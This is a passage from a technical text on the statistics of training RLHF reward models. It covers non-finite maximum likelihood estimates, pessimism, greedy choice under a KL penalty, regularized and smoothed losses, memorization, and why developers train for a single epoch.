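More predictable choices are easier to separate, so a finite estimate requires more data. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to other models of binary choice and to features with elliptical distributions, some of which have much heavier tails than the normal. According to *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023), the transition is also sharp in finite samples. The same paper notes that even a finite estimate needs correcting when $d$ is a substantial fraction of $n$, and that the known corrections do not work when the estimate is infinite.

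With 4,096 features, a dataset like HH-RLHF has about 39 times as many comparisons as features, far more than the table requires. But the table assumes normally distributed features, which vary in every comparison, so it doesn't account for rare ones. The three-response example has 1,001 comparisons for two free parameters and can still have no finite estimate. When developers train the whole network, it can often memorize every label, which makes the data separable at any realistic sample size.

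### A finite estimate can still pick the wrong response

Limiting the size of the weights makes every estimate finite but does not prevent wrong choices. Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove this with four responses and a linear reward. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and the estimated weights must sum to zero and have length at most 2, as in their error bound. Annotators compare B with C once and A with B in the other $n-1$ comparisons.

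| Response | Features | True reward | Typical estimate for large $n$ if B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

D is the best response. Nobody compares it with any other response, but the data still determine its reward well, because that reward equals the difference between the rewards of A and B. The weight on the first feature depends entirely on the single comparison between B and C. If B wins that comparison, which happens with probability 0.27, the MLE makes this weight as large as the limit allows. The policy then picks A or B, whose rewards are at least 1 lower than D's.

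More comparisons of A with B cannot correct this mistake. The theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the expected regret for every $n$ above one, but the printed proof uses a step that holds only for $n$ above 500. Analyzing the constrained fit directly proves a stronger lower bound of 0.26 for every $n$ above one.

### Pessimism

The policy fails because it treats a score based on one comparison as if it were as reliable as a score based on a thousand. Pessimism corrects for this by judging each policy by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data. Zhu and colleagues take all weight vectors within a distance $f$ of the estimate, where $f$ is the error bound for linear rewards and the distance is the norm $\|\cdot\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}$. They then choose the policy that maximizes

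$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\eta^\top\big(\bar\phi_\pi-v\big)\;-\;f\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\big\|,$$

where $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses. The first term is the estimated reward and the second is a penalty for uncertainty, which is large when the comparisons contain little information about such responses.

Subtracting the reference vector $v$ from the features changes every policy's reward by the same amount, but it also changes the penalty, because comparisons give information only about differences. If two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the first weight. With $v=0$ and a small $\lambda$, the penalty is therefore very large for both. Setting $v=(1,0)$ removes the shared feature and leaves a modest penalty. The paper suggests using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

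In the four-response problem with $v=0$, which is C's feature vector, the norm in the penalty is about $\sqrt n$ for A and B, about 1 for D, and zero for C. With 1,001 comparisons, the penalty on A and B is about 32 times the penalty on D. Since $f$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the penalty on D goes to zero as $n$ grows, while the penalty on A and B stays large enough to rule them out. The policy returns C until there is enough data to show that D is better, and choosing C loses only 0.1 in reward.

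The general guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;2f\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v)\big\|,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. To see why, split the regret into three parts. The best policy's true reward exceeds its pessimistic value by at most the right-hand side. Its pessimistic value is no higher than that of the chosen policy, which maximizes this quantity. And the chosen policy's pessimistic value is no higher than its true reward, as long as the true weights are among the plausible ones. Errors on other responses drop out, so the comparisons need to cover only the best policy. A policy that simply picks the top score has no such protection, because any response with an overestimated score can mislead it.

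No method can do much better. Let $\Lambda$ be the largest value that the norm in the bound may take with $v=0$ and $\lambda=0$. The linear theory then gives a lower bound on regret of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, which matches the upper bound's dependence on $d$, $n$ and $\Lambda$. The factor $\Lambda$ arises because the proof assigns one of the two leading candidates for each prompt only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of that prompt's comparisons, or 2 percent when $\Lambda=10$.

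Pessimism still requires a limit on the rewards, since subtracting a finite penalty from an infinite score leaves it infinite. It is also hard to apply to a neural network, because nobody has a fast and reliable way to find all the parameter settings that are plausible given the data. Zhu and colleagues mention several approximations from reinforcement learning and suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model already works as a form of pessimism.

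### When picking the top score is enough

Wu and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They prove that with a Kullback-Leibler penalty a policy can use the estimated rewards as they are, with no allowance for uncertainty. They call this the greedy choice. The policy that maximizes reward minus $\tau$ times the divergence is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

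With rewards between 0 and 1, this keeps every response within a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$ of its frequency under the reference model. At $\tau=0.1$ that factor is about 22,000, so a response that the reference model writes once in a million attempts can make up as much as 2 percent of the policy's answers.

This limit turns coverage of one policy into coverage of them all. If the dataset includes the reference model's typical responses often enough, it also covers every policy that the penalty allows, up to the same factor. The theorem makes this an explicit requirement through the coefficient

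$$\max_{x,y_1,y_2}\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\mu_1(y_1\mid x)\,\mu_2(y_2\mid x)},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ describe how often each response appears in first and second place in the data. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to this coefficient.

The theorem depends on coverage of the reference model, which the three-response example lacks. Suppose the reference model writes all three responses equally often, and limit the rewards to between 0 and 1. If response 3 wins its only comparison, the estimated rewards are about 1, 0 and 1. The policy's penalized reward is then 0.11 below the optimum with $\tau=1$ and 0.43 below with $\tau=0.1$. Further comparisons of responses 1 and 2 do not reduce this shortfall. They make the coefficient grow at least as fast as $n$, so the theorem's condition is never met. Without limits on the rewards,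 the policy would always return response 3, whatever the value of $\tau$.

The paper defines $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ by the responses that appear in the dataset. With free text, nearly every possible response is missing from any dataset, so the coefficient is infinite. The theorem is useful for language models only if $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ can instead refer to the distribution from which developers sampled the responses. The assumption then seems natural if annotators compare pairs of responses sampled from the reference model.

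The two results also measure success differently, since the greedy guarantee is for the penalized reward and the guarantee for pessimism is for the unpenalized reward. The penalized optimum gives up some reward to stay near the reference model. In simulations with six possible responses, Wu and colleagues found that greedy choice accumulated slightly more regret than methods that favour uncertain responses. The policies in these simulations collected new comparisons as they learned, so the results do not show how well greedy choice works when a fixed dataset has gaps.

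### Changing the loss

Developers can also regularize the reward model itself. The table shows how several changes affect two pairs of responses, each considered separately. One pair has a single win, and the other has 731 wins against 269.

| Change to the fit | Gap after a single win | Gap after 731 wins and 269 losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | 1.00 |
| No gap above 2 allowed | 2 | 1.00 |
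| Penalty of 0.05 times the squared gap | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| Rewards centred at zero | infinite | 1.00 |
| Margin of 1 | infinite | 1.65 |
| Soft labels of 0.9 and 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.78 |

A hard limit has little effect on well-measured gaps if the true gaps lie within it, but a response that won its only comparison still gets the highest score the limit allows. The four-response problem shows that this can make the policy choose the wrong response.

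A squared penalty shrinks estimates more smoothly. For a single win with gap $d$, we minimize

$$\log(1+e^{-d})+0.05\,d^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(-d)=0.1\,d$, which holds at $d=1.63$. The model then gives the winner a 0.84 probability of winning again. For the pair with a thousand comparisons, the same penalty moves the estimate by only about 0.0005.

The penalty has a Bayesian interpretation. Up to a constant, $0.05\,d^2$ is the negative logarithm of a normal density with mean zero and variance 10. Minimizing the penalized loss therefore finds the most probable gap, given the labels and a prior belief that gaps are typically around 3 in size. The prior has this variance only if the loss is a sum over comparisons. Many programs minimize the average loss instead, in which case a fixed penalty corresponds to a prior that becomes narrower as the data grow. In the three-response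 example, adding $0.05\,d^2$ for each of the two gaps to the average loss would shrink the well-measured gap from 1.00 to 0.68 and the other to about 0.005.

A penalty on each response's own score can change which response leads after a single comparison, whereas a penalty on the gap cannot. Response 1 has beaten response 2 hundreds of times, so its estimated score stays well above average, while a single win raises response 3's score only a little above zero. If the prior on each score has a standard deviation below about 0.82, response 1 stays ahead even when response 3 wins their only comparison. The true rewards in the example have a standard deviation of 0.47, so a prior that matched them would lead to the right choice. With the wider prior from the worked example, response 3 would still rank first.

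Centring addresses a different problem. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) combines several reward models by taking, for instance, their median or lowest score. Such a combination has no meaning if each model adds its own arbitrary shift to the rewards for a prompt. The paper therefore penalizes the sum of the two rewards in each comparison:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l))^2\big].$$

(It prints this term with a plus sign, but the objective is maximized, so the sign should be minus.) If every response has its own score and appears in only one comparison, the penalty doesn't affect the gap between the two rewards, which can move apart while their sum stays at zero. For a linear reward, the penalty is a quadratic function of the weights. If the summed feature vectors $\phi(x,y_w)+\phi(x,y_l)$ vary in every direction, it also keeps the weights finite, much as an ordinary squared penalty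 does.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trains a reward model with several output heads and uses the variance between their scores to measure uncertainty. Its loss includes one term that centres the rewards, so that arbitrary shifts between heads do not count as uncertainty, and another that penalizes the distance of each head's parameters from their random starting values. In Bayesian terms, this penalty is a normal prior centred on a different point for each head. The heads should then agree where comparisons are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce, so pessimistic methods can use their disagreement as the required estimate of uncertainty.

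A margin term replaces $\log\sigma(d)$ with $\log\sigma(d-m)$, so the preferred response needs a lead of $m$ for its modeled probability of being chosen to reach one half. Developers typically set a larger $m$ when the annotator reported a strong preference. This adds information about the size of the gap, but it does not prevent infinite estimates, and it makes the gap grow faster for a response that won its only comparison. The fitted gap also no longer equals the log-odds of a choice. With a margin of 1 on every comparison, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 1.65, and more data does not correct the error.

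*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) instead multiplies the log loss of each comparison by the strength of the preference when training its reward models, which start from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper cites earlier work in which this scaled loss did better than both the plain loss and a loss with a margin. Scaling has the same effect as counting a strong preference several times. If seven annotators slightly prefer the first response and three prefer the second with triple strength, the fitted gap is $\ln(7/9)=-0.25$ instead of $\ln(7/3)=0.85$. The reward then reflects how strongly people hold their preferences as well as how many people hold them. If the only data is a single win, there is still no finite estimate.

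Soft labels replace the recorded choice of 1 or 0 with a probability such as 0.9 or 0.1. The loss for a single win is then lowest at $\sigma(d)=0.9$, a gap of 2.20. Unlike the squared penalty, a fixed soft label also distorts gaps that the data measure well. A pair with a true win probability of 0.73 has an average soft label of 0.68, so its estimated gap falls from about 1 to 0.78, and more comparisons don't correct it. The distortion disappears if the labels reflect real uncertainty, for example if each label is the share of several annotators who chose that response. Commercial developers also used soft labels in 2025, with targets as extreme as 0.999 for pairs with a clear winner, which still allows a gap of 6.9.

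### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues proposed a way to soften labels only where the data are thin. Their method, iterative data smoothing, starts from the recorded labels $y_i$ and alternates between two updates in every epoch:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L,\qquad y_i\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,y_i+\beta\,\sigma(d_i).$$

The first update fits the model to the current labels, and the second moves each label towards the model's prediction. If a pair has many comparisons, its reward gap reaches its proper value before the labels have changed much. If a pair has only one comparison, the gap changes slowly, so the label drifts towards one half and the gradient on the gap shrinks.

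The paper makes this precise for a pair with $m$ comparisons, of which the first response wins a share $\mu$. If training lasts for a time $T$ with $\beta T\le\epsilon$, the squared difference between the predicted win probability and $\mu$ is at most

$$\max\big(2(1-e^{-\epsilon}),\;e^{-\mu(1-\mu)\,\alpha m T}\big).$$

The printed theorem omits the square, but its proof bounds the squared difference. The bound is small when $\epsilon$ is small and $\alpha mT$ is large, which requires many comparisons of the pair.

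Another theorem in the paper states that the method has only one resting point, where all rewards are equal, so training for too long would erase what the model had learned. But the analysis assigns one shared label to all comparisons of the same pair, whereas the algorithm updates each comparison's label separately. With separate labels, every reward function is a resting point once the labels match its predictions, and the step sizes determine which one training reaches.

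For small steps we can calculate the result. Let $\alpha$ be the step size for a single comparison and start from a gap of zero. Each comparison moves the gap by $\alpha(y_i-\sigma(d))$ and its own label by $-\beta(y_i-\sigma(d))$, so the two changes always have the ratio $\alpha$ to $\beta$. When training comes to rest, every label equals $\sigma(d)$, and adding up the changes gives

$$d=\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\sum_i\big(y_i-\sigma(d)\big),$$

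where $y_i$ now stands for the original labels. This is exactly the condition for minimizing the total log loss plus $\frac{\beta}{2\alpha}d^2$. Iterative data smoothing is therefore another way of applying a squared penalty, and the same argument works for any linear reward whose weights start at zero. If $\beta$ is a tenth of $\alpha$, a single win ends at a gap of 1.63, as in the worked example.

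This also helps explain the paper's first experiment, which used 60 comparisons, 10 or 20 possible responses, and the same kind of rarely compared response as the three-response example. The loss on the true distribution eventually rose for both the plain MLE and a pessimistic version without limits on the rewards, but it kept falling with data smoothing. Only the policy based on data smoothing settled on the best response. If the step sizes of 0.01 and 0.001 are applied to the average loss, as in the printed algorithm, they correspond to a prior on each score with a standard deviation of 0.41, which is narrow enough to keep the best response ahead after one upset. The experiment used a single random seed, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

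They also trained reward models with 125 million, one billion and three billion parameters on prompts and responses from HH-RLHF. A larger reward model supplied the labels by sampling from Bradley-Terry probabilities and served as the true reward for evaluating policies. The plain MLE began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss with data smoothing continued to fall. When a small language model was trained against the MLE's reward, its true reward declined after a few thousand steps, whereas it kept rising with data smoothing. On a dataset of summaries, the plain MLE's accuracy hardly dropped in later epochs, yet the policies trained against the two rewards still differed clearly in true reward.

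The label updates alone may not fully explain the method's results. The researchers also found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint on separate validation data at the end of each epoch, which by itself prevents much of the overfitting. They also set $\beta$ to 0.7, which leaves the original label with a weight of 0.3 after one epoch and 0.09 after two, so from then on the model trains almost entirely on its own earlier predictions. A variant that keeps the original labels but gives less weight to comparisons about which the model is unsure has the true rewards as a stationary point. In preliminary tests, this variant also overfitted and did worse than the original method.

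## Why reward models are trained for a single pass

Most theorems about maximum likelihood describe the reward function with the lowest log loss on the data. Developers of reward models usually stop training well before they reach it. They train on each comparison only once, because further passes tend to make the model's predictions worse on new comparisons.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried to train the policy and the reward model as one network with shared parameters. They had two million episodes for the policy but at most 60,000 labelled samples for the reward model. They could not keep the network good at both tasks without training for many epochs on the same labels, which led to overfitting, so they gave up the idea.

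The standard reference for the practice is the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with six billion parameters for one epoch on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts. Changing the learning rate by up to 50 percent made little difference, but with more epochs the model quickly overfitted and its validation loss clearly worsened.

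Other developers reached the same conclusion with very different amounts of data. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) drew on a pool of 2.9 million comparisons to train the reward models for Meta's chat models, and trained for one epoch because longer training had overfitted in earlier experiments. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) trained its reward models for only 155 steps of 32 comparisons each, about 5,000 in all, and still found that longer training overfitted.

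Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a report on a 111-billion-parameter language model, uses the strongest wording. It describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when a reward model is trained on the same data for a second epoch, and attributes the collapse to memorization. Cohere therefore extends training with more data instead of more passes. It trains its reward model for one pass on about four million lower-quality samples, relabelled by an ensemble of other reward models, and then on about 350,000 high-quality samples with soft labels.

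The peak learning rate in the second stage is 13 times lower, but the batches are 64 times smaller, so each sample has more weight in its update. By a rough calculation, one high-quality sample changes the network's parameters about five times as much as one sample from the first stage.

### Repeated responses within one pass

Ouyang and colleagues also found that a reward model overfitted within a single epoch when they shuffled all comparison pairs into one dataset. Their annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine produces 36 pairs, with each response in eight of them, so a single pass updated the model on the same response up to eight times.

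They then put all pairs from one prompt into the same batch. The network scores each response once, and a single update uses the average loss over all the pairs. This saves computation, since nine responses need only nine evaluations, and it greatly improved validation accuracy and log loss. Lambert adds that averaging gives every prompt equal weight, whereas a ranking of nine responses would otherwise count six times as much as a ranking of four.

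If every prompt has the same number of responses, the shuffled and grouped versions have the same total log loss and therefore the same exact minimizer. They differ only in the order and grouping of the updates, so the improvement must come from the path that training takes, which theorems about the minimizer do not cover.

A smaller experiment in *HelpSteer3* (2025) supports the same conclusion. A reward model was trained to prefer a good edit of a response to both a bad edit and no edit. Keeping the two kinds of pairs in the same batch gave slightly lower validation loss and slightly higher accuracy than separating them, which would update the model several times on the same good edit.

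### Two ways to overfit

"Overfitting" can mean that the log loss on new comparisons rises or that accuracy falls, and the first can happen without the second. Suppose a model ranks 70 percent of new comparisons correctly and gives every pair a gap of the same size $d$. Its log loss is

$$0.7\log(1+e^{-d})+0.3\log(1+e^{d}).$$

The loss reaches its minimum of 0.61 at a gap of $d=0.85$. If training makes the model more confident, tripling the gap without changing any ranking, $d$ becomes 2.5 and the loss rises to 0.83. Once the gap exceeds about 1.8, the loss is higher than that of a model with no information (0.693), even though accuracy is still 70 percent.

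Dividing all rewards by a suitable constant corrects this kind of overfitting, which does not affect a policy that only picks the highest-scoring response. But in reinforcement learning with a Kullback-Leibler penalty, tripling the rewards has the same effect as cutting the penalty $\tau$ to a third. A fall in accuracy is more serious because rescaling cannot restore the correct order of responses.

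The studies differ in what they measured. Zhu and colleagues tracked both quantities, as did Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, the most detailed study of repeated passes.

| Study | Log loss on new comparisons | Accuracy on new comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, several epochs | clearly worse | not given |
| Ouyang and colleagues, shuffled pairs in one epoch | worse than with grouped pairs | worse than with grouped pairs |
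| Zhu and colleagues, HH-RLHF | rises after one or two epochs | falls |
| Zhu and colleagues, summaries | slightly worse than with data smoothing | hardly falls |
| Verhoeven and colleagues, three epochs | best after one epoch | 2 to 3 points below its best |
| Touvron and colleagues | no measure given | no measure given |
| Cohere | no measure given | no measure given |

Rising loss is therefore better documented than falling accuracy, and the measured drops in accuracy are modest. No result in the table is as drastic as the collapse Cohere describes, but without a number or a metric for that collapse, we cannot tell whether the results conflict.

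Zhu and colleagues saw the loss rise even with labels simulated from the Bradley-Terry model, so overfitting can occur when annotators' choices follow that model.

### What the networks memorize

Verhoeven and colleagues used 57,900 comparisons from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment, in which participants chose among four responses from the same language model. They drew 25 overlapping subsets from each dataset. Each participant's comparisons were in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five, so no one's preferences could leak from the training data into the test data.

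They trained the same one-billion-parameter Llama model on each subset, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. These matrices had 22.5 million parameters, or 389 for every comparison in PRISM. The network first trained for one epoch to imitate the chosen responses, then for three epochs on the Bradley-Terry log loss, with a penalty that centres the rewards and, for PRISM, a margin based on participants' ratings.

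Validation loss and accuracy were best after the first of these three epochs. By the end of the third, accuracy had fallen from 65 to 63 percent on PRISM and from 72 to 69 percent on Community Alignment. The researchers deliberately trained past the best point to study memorization.

The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, and the average gradient size jumped. Five runs that continued for ten epochs showed the same pattern. Every comparison in the first epoch is new to the network. The second epoch starts with the weights from the end of the first, so a sudden drop in loss must come from having already trained on these comparisons.

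A drop in training loss at the start of the second epoch can be harmless. Suppose the reward gap for each pair of responses is the sum of a shared part, which also applies to new pairs, and a private part, which affects only that pair. The shared part favours one kind of response by 0.85, and annotators agree with it 70 percent of the time. If each visit to a pair moves its private part toward the recorded choice by one minus the predicted probability of that choice, the average training loss falls from 0.61 in the first epoch to 0.42 at the start of the second. Predictions for new pairs stay the same, and the updates to the shared part from agreeing and disagreeing annotations still nearly cancel.

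No part of a network is used for only one comparison, because each comparison shares some features with others. Memorizing one can therefore distort the network's predictions for similar ones, which would explain the lost accuracy.

To find out which comparisons the networks memorized, Verhoeven and colleagues calculated, for each pair,

$$\mathbb E\big[\,p\mid\text{pair in the training data}\,\big]-\mathbb E\big[\,p\mid\text{pair held out}\,\big],$$

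where $p$ is the probability that a model gives to the recorded choice. Most pairs had high values of both terms, and strongly memorized pairs were rare. A three-billion-parameter model gave similar results with fewer runs.

If memorized noise were the whole explanation, memorization should be strongest for labels that contradict the general pattern. Some results fit this. The networks generally favoured longer responses, responses that complied with the request, and responses from popular language models. They had to memorize the cases in which a participant preferred a short answer, a refusal or a response from an unpopular model. They also memorized comparisons from participants with less education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second recruitment wave.

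But memorization was also strong for pairs in which the participant had a clear preference, whose labels should be the least noisy. The researchers call this a misallocation, since an ideal model would generalize to the obvious cases and memorize the difficult ones. In PRISM, the probability the model gave to the participant's choice in a held-out pair hardly rose with the strength of the preference, except at the extremes. The network had trouble predicting these choices even though they were clear to the participant, so "easy" may be the wrong word for these pairs.

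The training objective also produces part of this effect in PRISM, because the margin in the loss requires a larger gap when the participant's ratings differ more. Strength of preference was still the best predictor of memorization in Community Alignment, where the loss had no margin, but the researchers had to infer that strength from prompts that several participants had answered.

The study covers small networks. Its estimates for single pairs are noisy because each pair was held out of only five runs. The researchers point out that the links between features and memorization are associations.

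### One step from equal scores

Zhu and colleagues explain the success of short training by uneven coverage. Their Theorem 3.1 gives the scores after one gradient step, when every response has its own score and all scores start out equal:

$$\hat r(a)-\hat r(a')=\alpha\,\big[(n_+(a)-n_-(a))-(n_+(a')-n_-(a'))\big].$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ count a response's wins and losses, and $\alpha$ is the step size, with constant factors absorbed. The formula holds because when all scores are equal, every predicted probability is one half, so each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount.

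Suppose response 1 beats response 2 in seven of ten comparisons and loses one comparison with response 3, which has no other comparisons. Wins minus losses are +3 for response 1, −4 for response 2 and +1 for response 3. One gradient step puts response 1 first, while the exact MLE puts response 3 infinitely far ahead. A response with a single comparison has a difference of at most +1, so one step cannot rank it above a response with many more wins than losses.

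The same rule can also rank a good response too low. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and C beats B in 18 of 20. Wins minus losses are +20 for A and +16 for C, so one step ranks A first. The MLE puts C ahead by 1.79 with a standard error of 0.77, which is fairly strong evidence that C is better. The count also ignores the strength of opponents. If all pairs meet equally often, wins minus losses give the same order as the MLE.

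The theorem does not directly describe an epoch, which consists of many steps, but we can follow the same mechanism over whole passes. The earlier example has true rewards 1, 0 and 0, a thousand comparisons of responses 1 and 2, and one comparison of responses 1 and 3, which response 3 wins. All scores start at zero, and each comparison moves the scores of the two responses compared by 0.1 times one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice.

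After one pass, response 1 has a score of about 0.47 and response 3 only 0.06. The many comparisons between responses 1 and 2 keep the gap between their scores near 1, while response 3's score rises a little in every pass. Apart from random fluctuations, it becomes the highest on the sixth pass. As before, the average loss for this mix of pairs barely reflects the mistake. Zhu and colleagues saw a clear rise in the loss in their simulations partly because they gave all pairs equal weight in the average, however rarely each pair appeared in the data.

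In a typical preference dataset nearly every response appears once, so under the theorem all winners get the same score and all losers share another. The theorem becomes useful when responses share features. For a linear reward that starts at zero, one gradient step makes the weights proportional to $\sum_i z_i$, the sum of the feature differences. A feature that appears in only one comparison therefore gets a small weight, while one that is consistently found in the preferred response across thousands of comparisons gets a large weight.

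Longer training changes the weights on rare features most. Near the minimum of a linear model's loss, training with small steps covers a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda T}$ of the distance to the minimum in a direction with curvature $\lambda$, where $T$ is the sum of the step sizes. The table compares a common direction with one that has a hundredth of the curvature.

| Direction | Learned after one pass | Learned after two passes |
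|---|---|---|
| Common ($\lambda T=5$ after one pass) | 99.3% | 99.995% |
| Rare ($\lambda T=0.05$ after one pass) | 4.9% | 9.5% |

The second pass adds almost nothing to the weight in the common direction but nearly doubles the weight in the rare direction, where the labels contain the most noise relative to information. Stopping after one pass therefore acts much like a squared penalty on the distance from the starting weights.

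If a second pass did harm only by moving the weights further, doubling the learning rate would have the same effect. Ouyang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by up to 50 percent had little effect, but that training was quite sensitive to the number of epochs. They report this only in a brief remark about preliminary choices, and a 50 percent change is smaller than a doubling. Still, the result suggests that reusing the same comparisons does harm beyond that caused by moving the weights further.

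### Fresh comparisons at every step

The theory of stochastic approximation, which Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro founded in 1951, explains why reusing comparisons matters. Let $\ell(\eta)$ be the expected log loss on new comparisons, and let $g_t$ be the gradient from the comparison at step $t$. In the first pass, the current weights $\eta_t$ do not depend on the comparison at step $t$, so if comparisons are independent draws from one distribution, the expected value of $g_t$ is exactly $\nabla\ell(\eta_t)$.

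In a single pass, the weights don't yet depend on each comparison when it is used, so training is noisy gradient descent on the loss for new comparisons, which developers want to reduce. In a second pass, the weights already depend on every comparison, and the gradient points towards a lower loss on the training data. Shuffling pairs from one ranking creates a similar dependence within the first pass, because the network has already trained on both responses by the time a later pair compares them.

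For a linear reward this leads to a guarantee. Keep the earlier limits $B$ on the weights and $L$ on the feature vectors, so that no gradient is longer than $2L$, and start at zero. One step of size $\alpha$ changes the squared distance to the true weights $\eta^*$ according to

$$\|\eta_{t+1}-\eta^*\|^2\;\le\;\|\eta_t-\eta^*\|^2-2\alpha\,g_t^\top(\eta_t-\eta^*)+4\alpha^2L^2.$$

Because the comparison is fresh and the loss is convex, the expected value of $g_t^\top(\eta_t-\eta^*)$ is at least the expected excess loss $\ell(\eta_t)-\ell(\eta^*)$. Adding up all $n$ steps and choosing $\alpha=B/(2L\sqrt n)$ gives, for the average $\bar\eta$ of the weights along the way,

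$$\mathbb E\,[\ell(\bar\eta)]-\ell(\eta^*)\;\le\;\frac{2LB}{\sqrt n}.$$

The number of features does not appear in the bound. With $LB=1$ and 50,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.009, which limits the root-mean-square gap error on new pairs to 0.41. The bounds for the MLE with 4,096 features were 2.7 and 1.95 under the same limit. A bound of the same order also holds for the MLE with limited weights, so the improvement doesn't show that one pass is better than the MLE. It comes from measuring the class of rewards by the length of its weight vectors instead of the number of weights. The rate is slower, however, and halving the limit on the gap error takes 16 times as many comparisons.

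Averaging the weights also improves precision. In the earlier example, a pair with true rewards 1 and 0 is compared a thousand times. With a constant step of 0.1 for each score, the final gap fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.32, no matter how long training lasts. The MLE has a standard error of 0.07, so the final weights are only about as precise as an MLE from 50 comparisons.

David Ruppert in 1988, and Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky in 1992, showed that averaging can recover the lost precision. If the step sizes shrink more slowly than $1/t$ but faster than $1/\sqrt t$, then under regularity conditions

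$$\sqrt n\,(\bar\eta-\eta^*)\;\to\;N\big(0,\;H^{-1}SH^{-1}\big),$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the expected loss at the true weights and $S$ is the covariance of a single gradient there. When the Bradley-Terry model is correct, both equal the Fisher information $F$, and the variance becomes $F^{-1}$. The MLE has the same variance, so in large samples one pass with averaging wastes no information.

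The result requires a fixed number of features, enough variation to identify the weights, and a loss that curves upwards around a finite minimum. None of these conditions is guaranteed when fine-tuning a language model. Developers also tend to use the final weights rather than an average. Ouyang et al. and Touvron et al. lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, which reduces the final fluctuations in a way similar to averaging. Verhoeven et al. kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up.

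### Recipes with more than one pass

Some reward models have been trained for longer without apparent harm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained until validation accuracy stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. In a separate analysis they trained for five epochs, and accuracy did not fall significantly. The models may well have become overconfident, but the paper does not report the log loss needed to check this.

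The number of trained parameters may also matter. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) used LoRA for two epochs on up to 400,000 comparisons. Validation loss levelled off during the second epoch and did not improve in the third. The paper limited full-parameter training to one epoch, on the grounds that it is more prone to overfitting. But using LoRA is not enough to make a second epoch helpful, since Verhoeven and colleagues also used it and got their best results after one. They had fewer comparisons and a constant learning rate, either of which could account for the difference.

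When the dataset is very small, one pass may be too little training. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) collected feedback on 2,835 training examples and trained its preference-based reward model for up to 30 epochs. With 24 examples per batch, one epoch is about 118 steps. The final model was the version with the best accuracy on development data, so it may have been trained for far fewer than 30 epochs.

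These recipes date from 2023 and 2024, and the newer evidence from Cohere and from Verhoeven and colleagues favours training for one pass. Softening the labels during training, as in iterative data smoothing, might allow more passes. Cohere uses soft labels that don't change during training, and it still avoids repeating data.

Repeating the training data is much less harmful in supervised fine-tuning, where a language model learns to imitate example answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs at this stage. Validation loss rose after the first epoch, but people preferred the answers the model gave after more training. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern with 5,000 examples. Validation loss was lowest by about two epochs and had risen by 40 to 120 percent on the harder tasks by the eighth, while the judged quality of the answers held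 steady or improved.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that as validation loss rose, the models became more confident and their accuracy on reasoning tasks kept improving. The higher loss mostly reflected overconfidence. These results do not carry over to reward models, which can lose accuracy when trained for too long. One likely reason is that an example answer contains hundreds of words to learn from, while a comparison contains only a single choice between two responses.

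The learning rate in later passes probably matters too. *Tele-LLMs* (2024) adapted language models to telecommunications texts, and the training loss of an eight-billion-parameter model also dropped at the end of each epoch. The researchers still judged two epochs best, and suggested that the very low learning rate in the second lets the model make final adjustments. For reward models this is a guess, because none of these studies varied the learning rate and the number of epochs together.

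### The estimator that developers use

The exact MLE depends only on the class of reward functions and the data. A reward model trained for one pass also depends on its starting weights, the learning rate, how the pairs are grouped into batches and the order of the comparisons. Cohere deliberately trains on its best data last, which would make no difference to the exact MLE.

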